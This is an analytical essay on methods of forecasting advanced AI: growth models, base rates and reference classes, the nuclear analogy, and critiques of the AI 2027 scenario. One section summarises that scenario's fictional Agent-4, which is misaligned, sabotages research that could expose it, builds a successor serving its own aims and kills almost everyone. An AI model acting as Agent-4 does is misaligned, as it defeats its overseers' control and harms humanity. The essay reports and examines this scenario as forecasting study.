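Garfinkel calls Hanson's sequence of modes "the neatest alternative" to hyperbolic growth, but thinks it more likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular and stayed below a rough ceiling. If Garfinkel is right, the foraging and farming eras had no steady doubling times to extrapolate from. One of his commenters, who had built a hyperbolic model, adds that he knows of no simple theory that would generate growth in separate bursts. The commenter also points out that Hanson's reasoning implies further transitions after the next one. An economy that doubled every few days would soon be due for another jump, to a doubling time of seconds, so the pattern has to break down at some point.

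Some of the argument survives these objections. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers it undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the industrial revolution than ever before, whether it sped up smoothly or in jumps. In Coefficient Giving's report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Tom Davidson uses this fact to argue, from what he calls an "ignorance perspective", that if we do not know why growth sped up in the past, we should give some probability to its speeding up again. This is a good reason not to treat today's growth rate as a maximum, but it does not give forecasters a date or a doubling time.

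### Forecasting without a precedent

Calling AI unprecedented does not produce a forecast either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophic risk from AI has no useful reference class, so estimates of its probability have no real foundation. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war have much the same problem. There has been one nuclear conflict in eighty years, but the group argues that no sensible forecaster would stick to that base rate after a leader had announced an attack. It thinks forecasters should use the best evidence they have and not treat uncertainty as a sign of safety.

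The AI Futures Project draws its evidence from trends in AI itself. It compares its dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor to one that the economist Tyler Cowen described in early March 2020. People he called "growthers" saw that COVID-19 cases were rising exponentially and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought this unlikely because the world seldom changes so quickly. The growthers were right, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it could have chosen a false alarm as its example, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. The growthers also had evidence beyond the rising case counts, because epidemiologists already understood how viruses spread from person to person.

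A forecaster who extends a trend in AI assumes that whatever drove it will continue, including spending on computers and the supply of new ideas. The forecaster also assumes that the measure, such as a test score, will keep the same relation to what matters, such as the ability to do a job. A third assumption is that past data are enough to identify the shape of the curve, but an exponential curve can look almost the same as the early part of one that later levels off.

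Models of the research feedback loop are meant to explain how AI could speed up its own development. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research and take 12 months to double the efficiency of AI software. The same computers can then do twice as much research. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will arrive after nine months and the one after that in less than seven, and progress will keep speeding up until something else limits it. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the next will take 15 months and progress will slow down. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder, which forecasters have to estimate from years in which people did most of the research. The calculation also assumes that researchers are the only thing in short supply. If experiments also need more computers, doubling the number of AI systems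 doing research will not double the pace.

Davidson applies standard growth models to the whole economy and supposes that AI systems, which companies can build like any other capital, replace human workers. More capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital, and growth typically becomes explosive. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects that such results depend on a "knife edge", because growth eventually slows if doubling all capital slightly less than doubles output.

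The objection is correct in the long run but may not matter for a long time. Suppose that doubling capital raises output by 87 percent, and that people keep investing the same share of output. By the time capital had grown a thousandfold, its growth rate would only have halved. The assumption that AI replaces all human labour is more doubtful. If people still had to do even a small share of the essential work, their speed would eventually limit output.

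## The case against resting a forecast on any one comparison

Forecasters who compare AI with electricity expect decades of gradual change, while those who think it has no technological precedent mostly expect faster change. Critics of both groups argue that the choice of comparison largely determines the forecast. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) make a version of this case. They think that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less about the technology than about how history works.

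### Three questions that engineers cannot settle

Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions that, in their view, technical knowledge does not settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how long a period predictions should cover, and what course technology takes in the long run. Every forecast includes an answer to all three, though sometimes only as an assumption.

Philosophers such as John Searle and Colin McGinn have argued that intelligence may depend on something in biology that no machine could have. Their argument matters less to forecasters than Fisher and Severini suggest, because an AI system that could do the work of a research laboratory would change the economy whether or not philosophers called it intelligent.

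The choice of period matters more. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has written several books on the future of AI, plots the growth of complexity from the Big Bang onwards and expects humans and machines to merge in the mid-2040s. The economist Daron Acemoglu looks no more than ten years ahead and expects AI to have small effects. But a forecaster in 1890 who looked only ten years ahead would also have found few effects of electricity to report.

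Fisher and Severini describe three possible long-run paths for technology, depending on whether innovations or the bottlenecks that hold them up grow faster. Technology stagnates if the bottlenecks grow faster and advances steadily if the two grow at the same rate. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and progress keeps accelerating.

People can look at the same data and disagree about which curve it follows. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, for an exponential curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Modis's preferred curve has failed too. In 2005, he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected it to stop at around 72 percent of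 people, but in the United States the figure is now about 92 percent. He had said that the forecast was only notional.

Fisher and Severini conclude that these questions may never be fully answerable. That seems too pessimistic about the third question, at least over short periods, because researchers can try to measure whether each improvement in AI takes more work than the last. They also say that people who expect a transformation have the heavier burden of argument, since they need the answers to all three questions to support their view. This is true of someone who calls AGI inevitable, but a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance only has to find those answers plausible.

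### One history, three forecasts

AGI would be the solution to a hard problem in computer science, the achievement of a goal scientists have pursued for decades, and a technology that changes how everyone works. Each description puts it in a different reference class with a different base rate, and a forecaster can't tell from the data which class to use. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

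Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* helps show how much the choice of comparison matters. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew only that nobody had built it yet and how much effort had gone into AI since a Dartmouth College workshop launched the field in 1956.

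In the simplest version of Davidson's model, each year counts as one attempt. The forecaster chooses *f*, the chance of success in the first year, and lowers the estimate after each failure. With the rate of learning he prefers, after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/*f* + *n*). If *f* is 1/100, the chance falls to 1/170 after seventy failed years.

To get the chance of success within the next ten years, we multiply together the chances of failing in each of them: 169/170 × 170/171 × … × 178/179. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 169/179, so the chance of at least one success is 10/179, or 5.6 percent. In general, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

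*m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1).

The table applies this formula to the next ten years after seventy years of failure, using the top, middle and bottom of Davidson's preferred range for *f*.

| *f* | Where the figure comes from | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | An upper limit. Davidson counts ten transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. | 5.6% |
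| 1/300 | Eleven past successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. Davidson allows for the missing failures by assuming a 25% chance of success within a century. | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | An example with made-up numbers, in which a scientific field has at least a 5% chance of reaching an ambitious goal within 50 years. | 0.9% |

The highest of the three forecasts is six times the lowest, although all three forecasters have seen the same seventy years of failure. More years of failure would narrow this gap very slowly, since it would take about 800 years before the highest forecast was only twice the lowest.

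Davidson also considers famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of them each year, and an *f* of 1/170 gives a 4 percent chance of AGI within ten years. He has better data for this class than for any other, but he finds it the least informative, because proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI. He calls all his arguments for particular values of *f* fairly weak and thinks people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

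Forecasters also have to decide what counts as an attempt. With an *f* of 1/300 and one attempt per year, Davidson estimated a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. His estimate rose to 15 percent when he instead counted increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI systems, because he expected that power to grow quickly. If the yearly attempts began in 5000 BC, on the view that people were already trying to automate their work, the estimate falls to about 0.2 percent. Davidson considers this figure misleading because technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times, so a year then should count for less.

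A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a LessWrong forum post explaining the model, objects that there is no clear-cut first attempt to which anyone could assign a probability. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by asking about the median instead. In Davidson's preferred version, an *f* of 1/300 means an even chance of success within the first 299 years. People may find that easier to judge, but they still have to judge it by thinking of other projects.

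Davidson deliberately leaves AI systems' current capabilities and rate of improvement out of the model. It would give the same result whether AI had made no progress since 1956 or lacked only one ability needed for AGI. Davidson therefore intends the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust as they consider other evidence.

Strong evidence makes the starting point matter less, but it may still matter a good deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that recent progress in AI is fifty times more likely in a world where AGI is less than ten years away than in one where it is not. The forecaster who started at 5.6 percent should then move to about 75 percent, and the one who started at 0.9 percent should move to about 32 percent. The gap between them has shrunk from a factor of six to little more than two, but they still disagree about whether AGI will probably arrive within ten years.

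### How to take an analogy apart

A forecaster with only one past case cannot calculate a base rate but can still check whether the case supports the prediction. In *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of two things into those they share, those they do not share, and those that nobody has yet compared. Gas molecules and billiard balls both move and collide, for example, but gas molecules have no colour. Predictions come from the third group. A scientist who has found that molecules collide like billiard balls can ask whether they also obey the same laws of motion.

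Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a similar method to government officials and described it in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to list the likenesses and differences between a past case and the present before using the past case as a guide, and to separate what they knew from what was unclear and what they presumed. In one of their cases, the swine flu scare of 1976, an American soldier died of a virus that resembled the one behind the deadly pandemic of 1918. It was unclear whether the new virus would spread, but the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

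A long list of similarities can be persuasive without being relevant. Hesse held that an analogy supports a prediction only if the shared features are causally connected to the predicted one. The forecaster therefore needs to state the prediction exactly, find out what caused that outcome in the past case, and ask whether the same cause is present in the new one. A difference matters only if it would stop the cause from working. The forecaster can then investigate whatever remains unknown.

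### Applying the test to nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual justification in these works is that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could cause global harm. The works also list many differences: AI is software, it improves very quickly, it has uses across the whole economy, and private companies lead its development. People also disagree more about AI's risks than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. It is still unknown whether AI has anything like a critical mass, and whether the most advanced systems will always need scarce equipment.

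We cannot use these lists to judge whether AI will be "like nuclear weapons" in general, because the comparison supports several separate predictions. One is that AI will cross a threshold suddenly. Nuclear weapons did this because of the chain reaction, in which a splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows explosively if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out below that threshold.

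The research feedback loop could have a similar threshold, since AI progress would speed up by itself only if each improvement brought the next one sooner. This is a better reason for the comparison than that both technologies are powerful, because it concerns why the change would be sudden. But in 1939, six years before anyone exploded a bomb, physicists measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, and forecasters have no comparably reliable measurement for AI research. The speeds also differ, since a nuclear explosion is over in about a millionth of a second, while AI researchers may wait days or months for the results of an experiment.

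The chain reaction may also be only part of the reason the atomic bomb arrived suddenly. In a discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter argues that physics isn't the whole explanation, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the technical achievement. If so, the bomb arrived suddenly partly because a government at war paid for enormous factories, and a forecaster who relies on the comparison would also have to ask whether anyone will make a similar effort for AI.

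A second prediction is that only a few countries or companies will be able to build the technology, and that inspectors will be able to find them. This was true of nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and radioactive. Training the most advanced AI systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers, so several of the works Hatz reviews propose controlling chips as nuclear materials are controlled. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Once a company has trained a system, someone could also copy the file that contains it, which is impossible with plutonium. The comparison therefore gives some support to the prediction that few organisations will train the most advanced systems, as long as doing so takes many chips, but much less to the prediction that few will have them.

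Nuclear history also suggests how rival countries will respond to proposals for international control. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed dangerous nuclear activities over to an international body. According to one of the works in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only later, when each could destroy the other. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it feared being permanently weaker, so it seems reasonable to expect that a country behind in AI would reject a treaty that kept it behind. That fear did not depend on how nuclear weapons work, so most of the technical differences between them and AI are irrelevant to this prediction.

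Even this prediction depends on very little evidence. The world has developed nuclear weapons only once, and we cannot rerun the 1940s with a different American proposal to see whether the Soviet Union would have accepted it. Most of the works Hatz reviews were also written to draw policy lessons rather than to forecast. A policymaker may decide to guard against something that happened once, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely it is to happen again.

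### Which effects follow from the technology itself

Researchers at Google have proposed a similar test for comparisons about culture. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) complain that people who compare AI to the printing press rarely say which property they mean. It might be the number of copies, the challenge to established authorities or the speed of cultural change, and each would suggest a different policy.

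Qadri and her colleagues ask which human activity a technology affects, by what principle it organises that activity, and by what technical mechanism it does so. The activity matters because the same machine can affect different activities in quite different ways. The telegraph gave newspapers short factual reports and made modern financial speculation possible.

They then separate *structural* consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from *contingent* ones, which depend on what people and institutions choose to do. The end of scribes' copying errors was structural, because printers could make thousands of identical copies of a text. The division of the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also required people to translate religious texts into everyday languages and local princes to protect the reformers. A forecaster who used the printing press as a precedent could therefore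 be fairly confident that AI will make some kinds of text much cheaper, but not that it will split a major institution.

In one example, Qadri and colleagues compare a language model with an index. Both help people find information, but an index points to a source that the reader can check, while a language model generates an answer from patterns across its training data. They conclude that losing track of sources follows from how language models work. Developers can make a model look up documents and cite them, but the researchers think this solves only part of the problem, because the model still blends what it finds into a new text.

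People can dispute whether a consequence is structural. For example, AI systems may be hard to understand because of how they work, or because companies have not invested enough in studying them. Calling a consequence structural is in effect a prediction that engineers will not find a way around it, and that prediction needs its own evidence. The framework also does not help with timing, since a forecaster can know that a consequence follows from a mechanism without knowing how many years it will take to appear.

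### How the choice of cases changes the base rate

A forecast based on many cases instead of a single analogy can still mislead if the cases are unrepresentative, as the technologies that come to mind first usually are. We remember those technologies for their large effects, so few people compare AI to the supersonic airliner. Davidson's eleven examples are all successes, so they show how long successful projects took but not how many projects failed.

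*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, is an unusually thorough attempt to count how often technologies suddenly leap ahead, as a guide to whether AI will. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was one of its main authors.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 points a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. That 200-point increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only 5, so the researchers would record a jump of 95 years. By this method, the first nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released by a given weight of explosive.

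The researchers examined 38 trends and found that 15 contained at least one jump equal to a century or more of progress. They deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain such a jump, so this result doesn't mean that AI has a 39 percent chance of one. They say their figures are at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. A forecaster who relied only on their collection would see too few of the many products that improved gradually.

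The base rate also depends on whether the forecaster asks about a technology's whole history or only the next ten years. In the same study, 32 percent of the trends had at least one jump of a century or more that clearly broke with the earlier trend. But many of the trends cover hundreds of years, and the average trend had only 0.001 such jumps a year, which implies about a 1 percent chance of one in a given decade.

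The choice of measure makes a similar difference. AI Impacts found jumps of at least a century in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, in 3 of the 8 that tracked a technical feature, and in none of the 6 that tracked a proxy for a product's performance. Nuclear weapons were a jump in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they gave more explosive power per dollar, though the evidence was weak. Chess programs' ratings never jumped by even ten years between 1984 and 2018. Before using any of these figures, a forecaster has to decide whether a jump in AI means a jump in test scores, in the cost of doing a task or in economic output.

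AI might still be an exception. Besides self-improvement and the ease of releasing software, AI Impacts' *The Biggest Technological Leaps* gives two reasons why some people expect a jump: a single insight can greatly improve software, and intelligence may have simple ingredients. These reasons concern what would cause a jump rather than how often jumps have happened. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the chance of a particular jump at "quite low" when nothing special is known about the technology. It finds the arguments that AGI is different unconvincing, "but not decisively so".

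### Forecasting with more than one comparison

One objection is that forecasters have to compare AI with something. Even someone who extends a trend in AI treats the field's past as a guide to its future. Every comparison also fails in some respect, so pointing out failures gives no reason to prefer one forecast to another.

Hatz replies that comparisons can be useful even when the two cases are not very similar. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivalry over AI might work and where it might differ. It also contains failed policies to learn from, and it shows that governments have seriously discussed proposals that would normally seem extreme. This is a good defence of the comparison for policymakers, but it helps forecasters less because none of these uses produces a date or a probability.

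Davidson's answer is to use several reference classes and give each a weight. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had found the three values of *f* in the table equally plausible. After seventy years of failure, the highest value deserves less weight, because it made failure less likely. The chance of seventy failures in a row was 59 percent if *f* was 1/100, 81 percent if it was 1/300, and 93 percent if it was 1/1000. Adjusting the weights in proportion to these chances gives about 25, 35 and 40 percent, and the combined chance of AGI within the next ten years is 2.7 percent.

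The forecaster still has to choose the starting weights, and someone else could choose different ones. But readers can see the weights and check how much changing them alters the answer, which they cannot do when a forecaster declares that AI is the new electricity. Experiments are needed to test whether people who compare several cases also make more accurate forecasts.

A forecaster can also use different comparisons for different parts of a forecast. Factory electrification may be a reasonable guide to how quickly an established company will reorganise its work, and the Baruch Plan may be a reasonable guide to how a country that is behind in AI will respond to a treaty. If the two outcomes affect each other, as when a government that fears a rival forces companies to adopt AI sooner, the forecaster has to work out that connection separately.

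Averaging several reference classes cannot correct an error they all share. Davidson's classes and AI Impacts' collection come from a time when people did the research, so a research feedback loop could make all their base rates wrong in the same direction.

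## The case for one detailed story of the future

Forecasters have to decide how many futures to describe, as well as which parts of the past to rely on. The best-known forecast that tells one detailed story is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as AI systems take over its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. In 2021 he had written a shorter story of the same kind, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he and his co-authors consider surprisingly successful.

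### One story, two endings

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario, recalls writing the first draft in early 2024. The authors worked forward from the present, repeatedly asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant played a role and pursued its aims, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

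The authors consider the story much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because they based the early part mostly on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI speeds up the company's work on algorithms by 50%. China steals its best model in February 2027, and a month later a new model automates coding. By September, a system called Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning it has aims its developers did not intend, and that it is sabotaging research that might expose this. A whistleblower gives their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind.

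The story splits here into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 in both, so only two people would need to change their minds to turn one ending into the other.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | The committee votes to slow down |
| What follows | Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own aims | OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains models that reason in readable English |
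| American-Chinese deal | 2029, a secret bargain between two misaligned AI systems | July 2028, with only the Chinese system misaligned |
| 2030 | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | People survive and begin to settle the solar system |

The authors wrote the race ending first and considered it more plausible. Lifland told AXRP that they added the second ending partly to show what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem more confident than they were. For a while they tried to write a good ending in which people had more than two or three months to make AI safe, but they could not make the international politics believable. Lifland found this failure informative. It may show how hard such a slowdown would be to arrange, or only that the authors could not think of a way.

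### What a story forces its author to work out

People can say that AI might "take over" without explaining who would let it. A writer who has to account for every month must decide what an AI company, its rivals and governments do next, and why. Readers can then point to the first step they disagree with, and compare the story with events a few years later. AI 2027 promised prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

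The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) recommends the same discipline for policy proposals. While writing their next story, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. They then noticed that each country would need to check the other's compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist, so they went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it. This also changed which policies they wanted governments to pursue first. Someone arguing for a pause in general terms could easily have missed the problem, because it appears only when the pause has a date by which the technology must be ready.

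Writing a story can also test an analogy. For example, people recommend retraining because they compare AI with earlier automation. The AI Futures Project asks what would happen if AI could do all knowledge work. Workers might move into manual jobs, but the writer would have to say whether there were enough of those jobs and how long automated researchers would take to build robots that could do them too.

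The group also suggests asking whether the imagined world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone in it has already done whatever best serves their interests. For example, countries that have signed a treaty will probably look for ways to cheat, so the writer has to explain what stops them. One reader objected that leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. If so, a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be consistent but still turn out wrong.

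Many incompatible stories can be consistent, so passing these tests does not make a story likely. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should insist on seeing one but should not award the contract just because it exists. The group also admits that a story doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of, since nobody can gracefully write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". Writers may also become too confident in events because they have imagined them in detail. The group therefore recommends policies that would also work in quite different futures, and it has begun writing some of them. In one, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it.

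### A plan in the form of a story

The AI Futures Project published its next long story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay *superintelligence*, AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the two countries agree on a verified ban on runaway feedback loops in AI research and use the extra decade to make AI safe and spread control of it widely.

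Plan A describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction", but one plausible enough to aim for. Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the two governments never make such a deal, that will not be a failed forecast. But the plan relies on conditional forecasts, such as that inspectors could detect cheating and that ten years would be long enough. Critics can dispute those without waiting until 2040. One commenter doubts that politicians will have accepted the AI safety community's view of AI and of the race with China by 2028, and asks why the government in the story never takes over the AI companies.

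The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes what its authors thought would most likely keep people in control, starting from a bad situation. It is neither a recommendation nor what they most expected, and they do not endorse many of the choices in it.

### Ten likely steps and one unlikely path

The main criticism of forecasting with a single story is that the whole story can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent.

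But the steps in a story about AI are rarely independent, because several of them may have the same cause. Suppose AI systems have a 75 percent chance of being good at AI research. If they are, each of the ten steps is 98 percent likely; otherwise, each is only 26 percent likely. Each step still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the whole path now has a chance of about 61 percent. That chance could never exceed 80 percent, since a path can't be more likely than any one of its steps.

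Dependence can also make a path less likely. In *AI 2027*, frightening progress leads to a leak and a public backlash, which make it harder for the company to keep going. A forecaster can account for dependence by estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying those estimates gives the probability of the whole path, whether or not the steps are independent. Ten steps at 80 percent each still give 11 percent, while ten at 95 percent each give 60 percent. Critics who multiply ten probabilities therefore need to say whether they estimated them this way.

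The most likely path can still be improbable. If a forecast has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, there is an 11 percent chance that all ten happen. This is the most likely of the 1,024 possible combinations, and no other has more than a 2.7 percent chance. But exactly one step can fail in ten ways, with a全 total probability of 27 percent, and exactly two can fail in 45 ways, with a total probability of 30 percent. Readers may overlook how improbable a detailed path is because of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed account more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

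Lifland told AXRP about a related problem. If some extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for the month will never include one, even though there is a 67 percent chance of at least one over three years. The resulting story has too few surprises, and Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have contained more. Adding them would have made the story more realistic overall, but each particular surprise would almost certainly have been wrong.

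The authors accept that many of their details are improbable. They had to give their fictional AI specific aims, for example, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of those aims at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He says they tried to choose the most likely answer on the points that mattered most, such as how AI would develop and how far governments would get involved. Judging the story on those points is therefore fairer than judging it on every detail, but readers have to work out for themselves which points the authors would defend.

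### How the press read the date

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explained in a footnote that the story showed "something like our mode" for the arrival of AGI (AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks), and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gave the figures in January 2026.

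| | Median for AGI, April 2025 | Median for AGI, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

When the authors began writing in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. It had moved to 2028 by the time they published, but Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting. Forecasters who publish only a probability can change it in a minute, so a long story is more likely to be out of date when it comes out.

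Much of the press missed the footnote's distinction. An article in *Inc.*, which a blog reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. In the story's race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and AI kills people in 2030. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and AI kills no one. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* did explain that 2027 had never been a certainty, but called it a "central estimate", which sounds like a median.

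The AI Futures Project says that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others also compared the old mode with a date that a newer model produced from median settings, which made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as it does in the authors' graph, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Some reporters also mistook a date calculated from Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view.

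The authors wrote to the publications, and one author reported in the comments on the clarification that only one publication had replied, denying any mistake. The authors concede that they did not report their medians prominently. They also put 2027 in the title, and a reader who sees one year there and one sequence of events in the text will naturally take both as the prediction. They added a paragraph about the mode to the foreword in November 2025, seven months after publication.

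### titotal's critique of the timelines model

*AI 2027* came with a quantitative model meant to support its dates. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

Part of the model extends a trend in the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the time horizon for coding tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. In some runs of the model, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

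Under that assumption, if the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about 4, and an infinite number of doublings takes 50 months in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, wherever it starts. A system that can do 15-minute tasks today would reach tasks that take a working month in about 31 months. A system that can do only 15-second tasks, a time horizon 60 times shorter, would get there in about 40 months, nine months later. If every doubling took 5 months, it would be about 30 months behind.

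titotal argued that the authors had given little justification for this curve, that it fitted past data poorly, and that it made the forecast strangely insensitive to how capable AI already was. He also found that the curve in a widely shared graph had not come from the model at all.

Lifland defended the idea that doublings get faster, arguing that someone who can do a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. But he and his coauthors accepted some of the corrections. In July 2025, they added a note to *AI 2027* that changes to the forecast had pushed the median for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half, while leaving 2027 a serious possibility. That month, Lifland also moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. In December, they replaced the graph because they had made the original curve incorrectly.

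Lifland's account to AXRP helps explain why the story did not change. The authors finished the timelines model late and used it mainly to explain their reasoning, so the story's dates had not come from it. A flaw in the model therefore does not refute the story. For the same reason, the model was never independent evidence for 2027, though many readers probably thought it was.

### Why surprises may cause more delay than speed

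Another objection is that a story includes only the obstacles its writers thought of, and that unforeseen events delay plans more often than they speed them up. Suppose a company needs both chips and electricity to train its next model, and each is equally likely to arrive three months early or three months late. If the two are independent, both arrive early only a quarter of the time, so the company starts late three quarters of the time.

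Lifland allowed for something like this in his probabilities. The two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, partly because the model might have left something out. The story includes no such allowance, which is one reason its events happen earlier than its authors' median forecasts.

However, the history of those medians shows that surprises can also make AGI seem closer. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests of AI ability, and he made his median ten years earlier. Since early 2025, both men have moved their dates later, but by much less. Unforeseen obstacles are a good reason to expect a planned sequence of steps to run late, but a weaker reason to expect AGI later than forecasters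 think, because researchers may find an unplanned shortcut.

### Whether the other side should write a story too

People who expect AI to spread slowly have not produced a rival to *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, reply that such scenarios, with events tied to dates, make sense only within the other side's worldview. If a feedback loop inside one or two companies determines everything else, an author can describe the world's future by following those companies. But if AI's effects depend on how thousands of hospitals, courts and firms adapt, no single sequence of events is important enough to represent the rest.

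This is a good reason not to write a month-by-month story about slow diffusion, but Narayanan and Kapoor should still name dates. If AI will take decades to transform the economy, then certain things should not have happened by 2030, and they could list those things without inventing a company or a plot.

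## The case for a set of contrasting scenarios

A government deciding this year how many data centres to approve has to act before it knows how AI will develop. Scenario planners say that if nobody can supply trustworthy probabilities, officials can write several deliberately different scenarios, work out how each plan would fare in all of them, and choose a plan that does tolerably well in every one. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) justifies this approach by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty, which more data or calculation cannot resolve and in which people do not know even the range of possible outcomes. The claim about data is slightly too strong, since better data on whether AI research is getting harder would narrow the range, but that data may come after the government has to decide.

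### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation that then worked mainly for the air force, because nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers. He and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as an imagined sequence of events that draws attention to causes and to the points at which someone must decide. Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts how Shell's planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s in which oil-producing states restricted supply and others in which no crisis came, so the company's executives had already thought through a disruption when the 1973 embargo began. Shell benefited from preparation rather than successful prediction, since a set that includes both a crisis and no crisis is almost bound to include what happens.

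### How the UK government got from 32 futures to five

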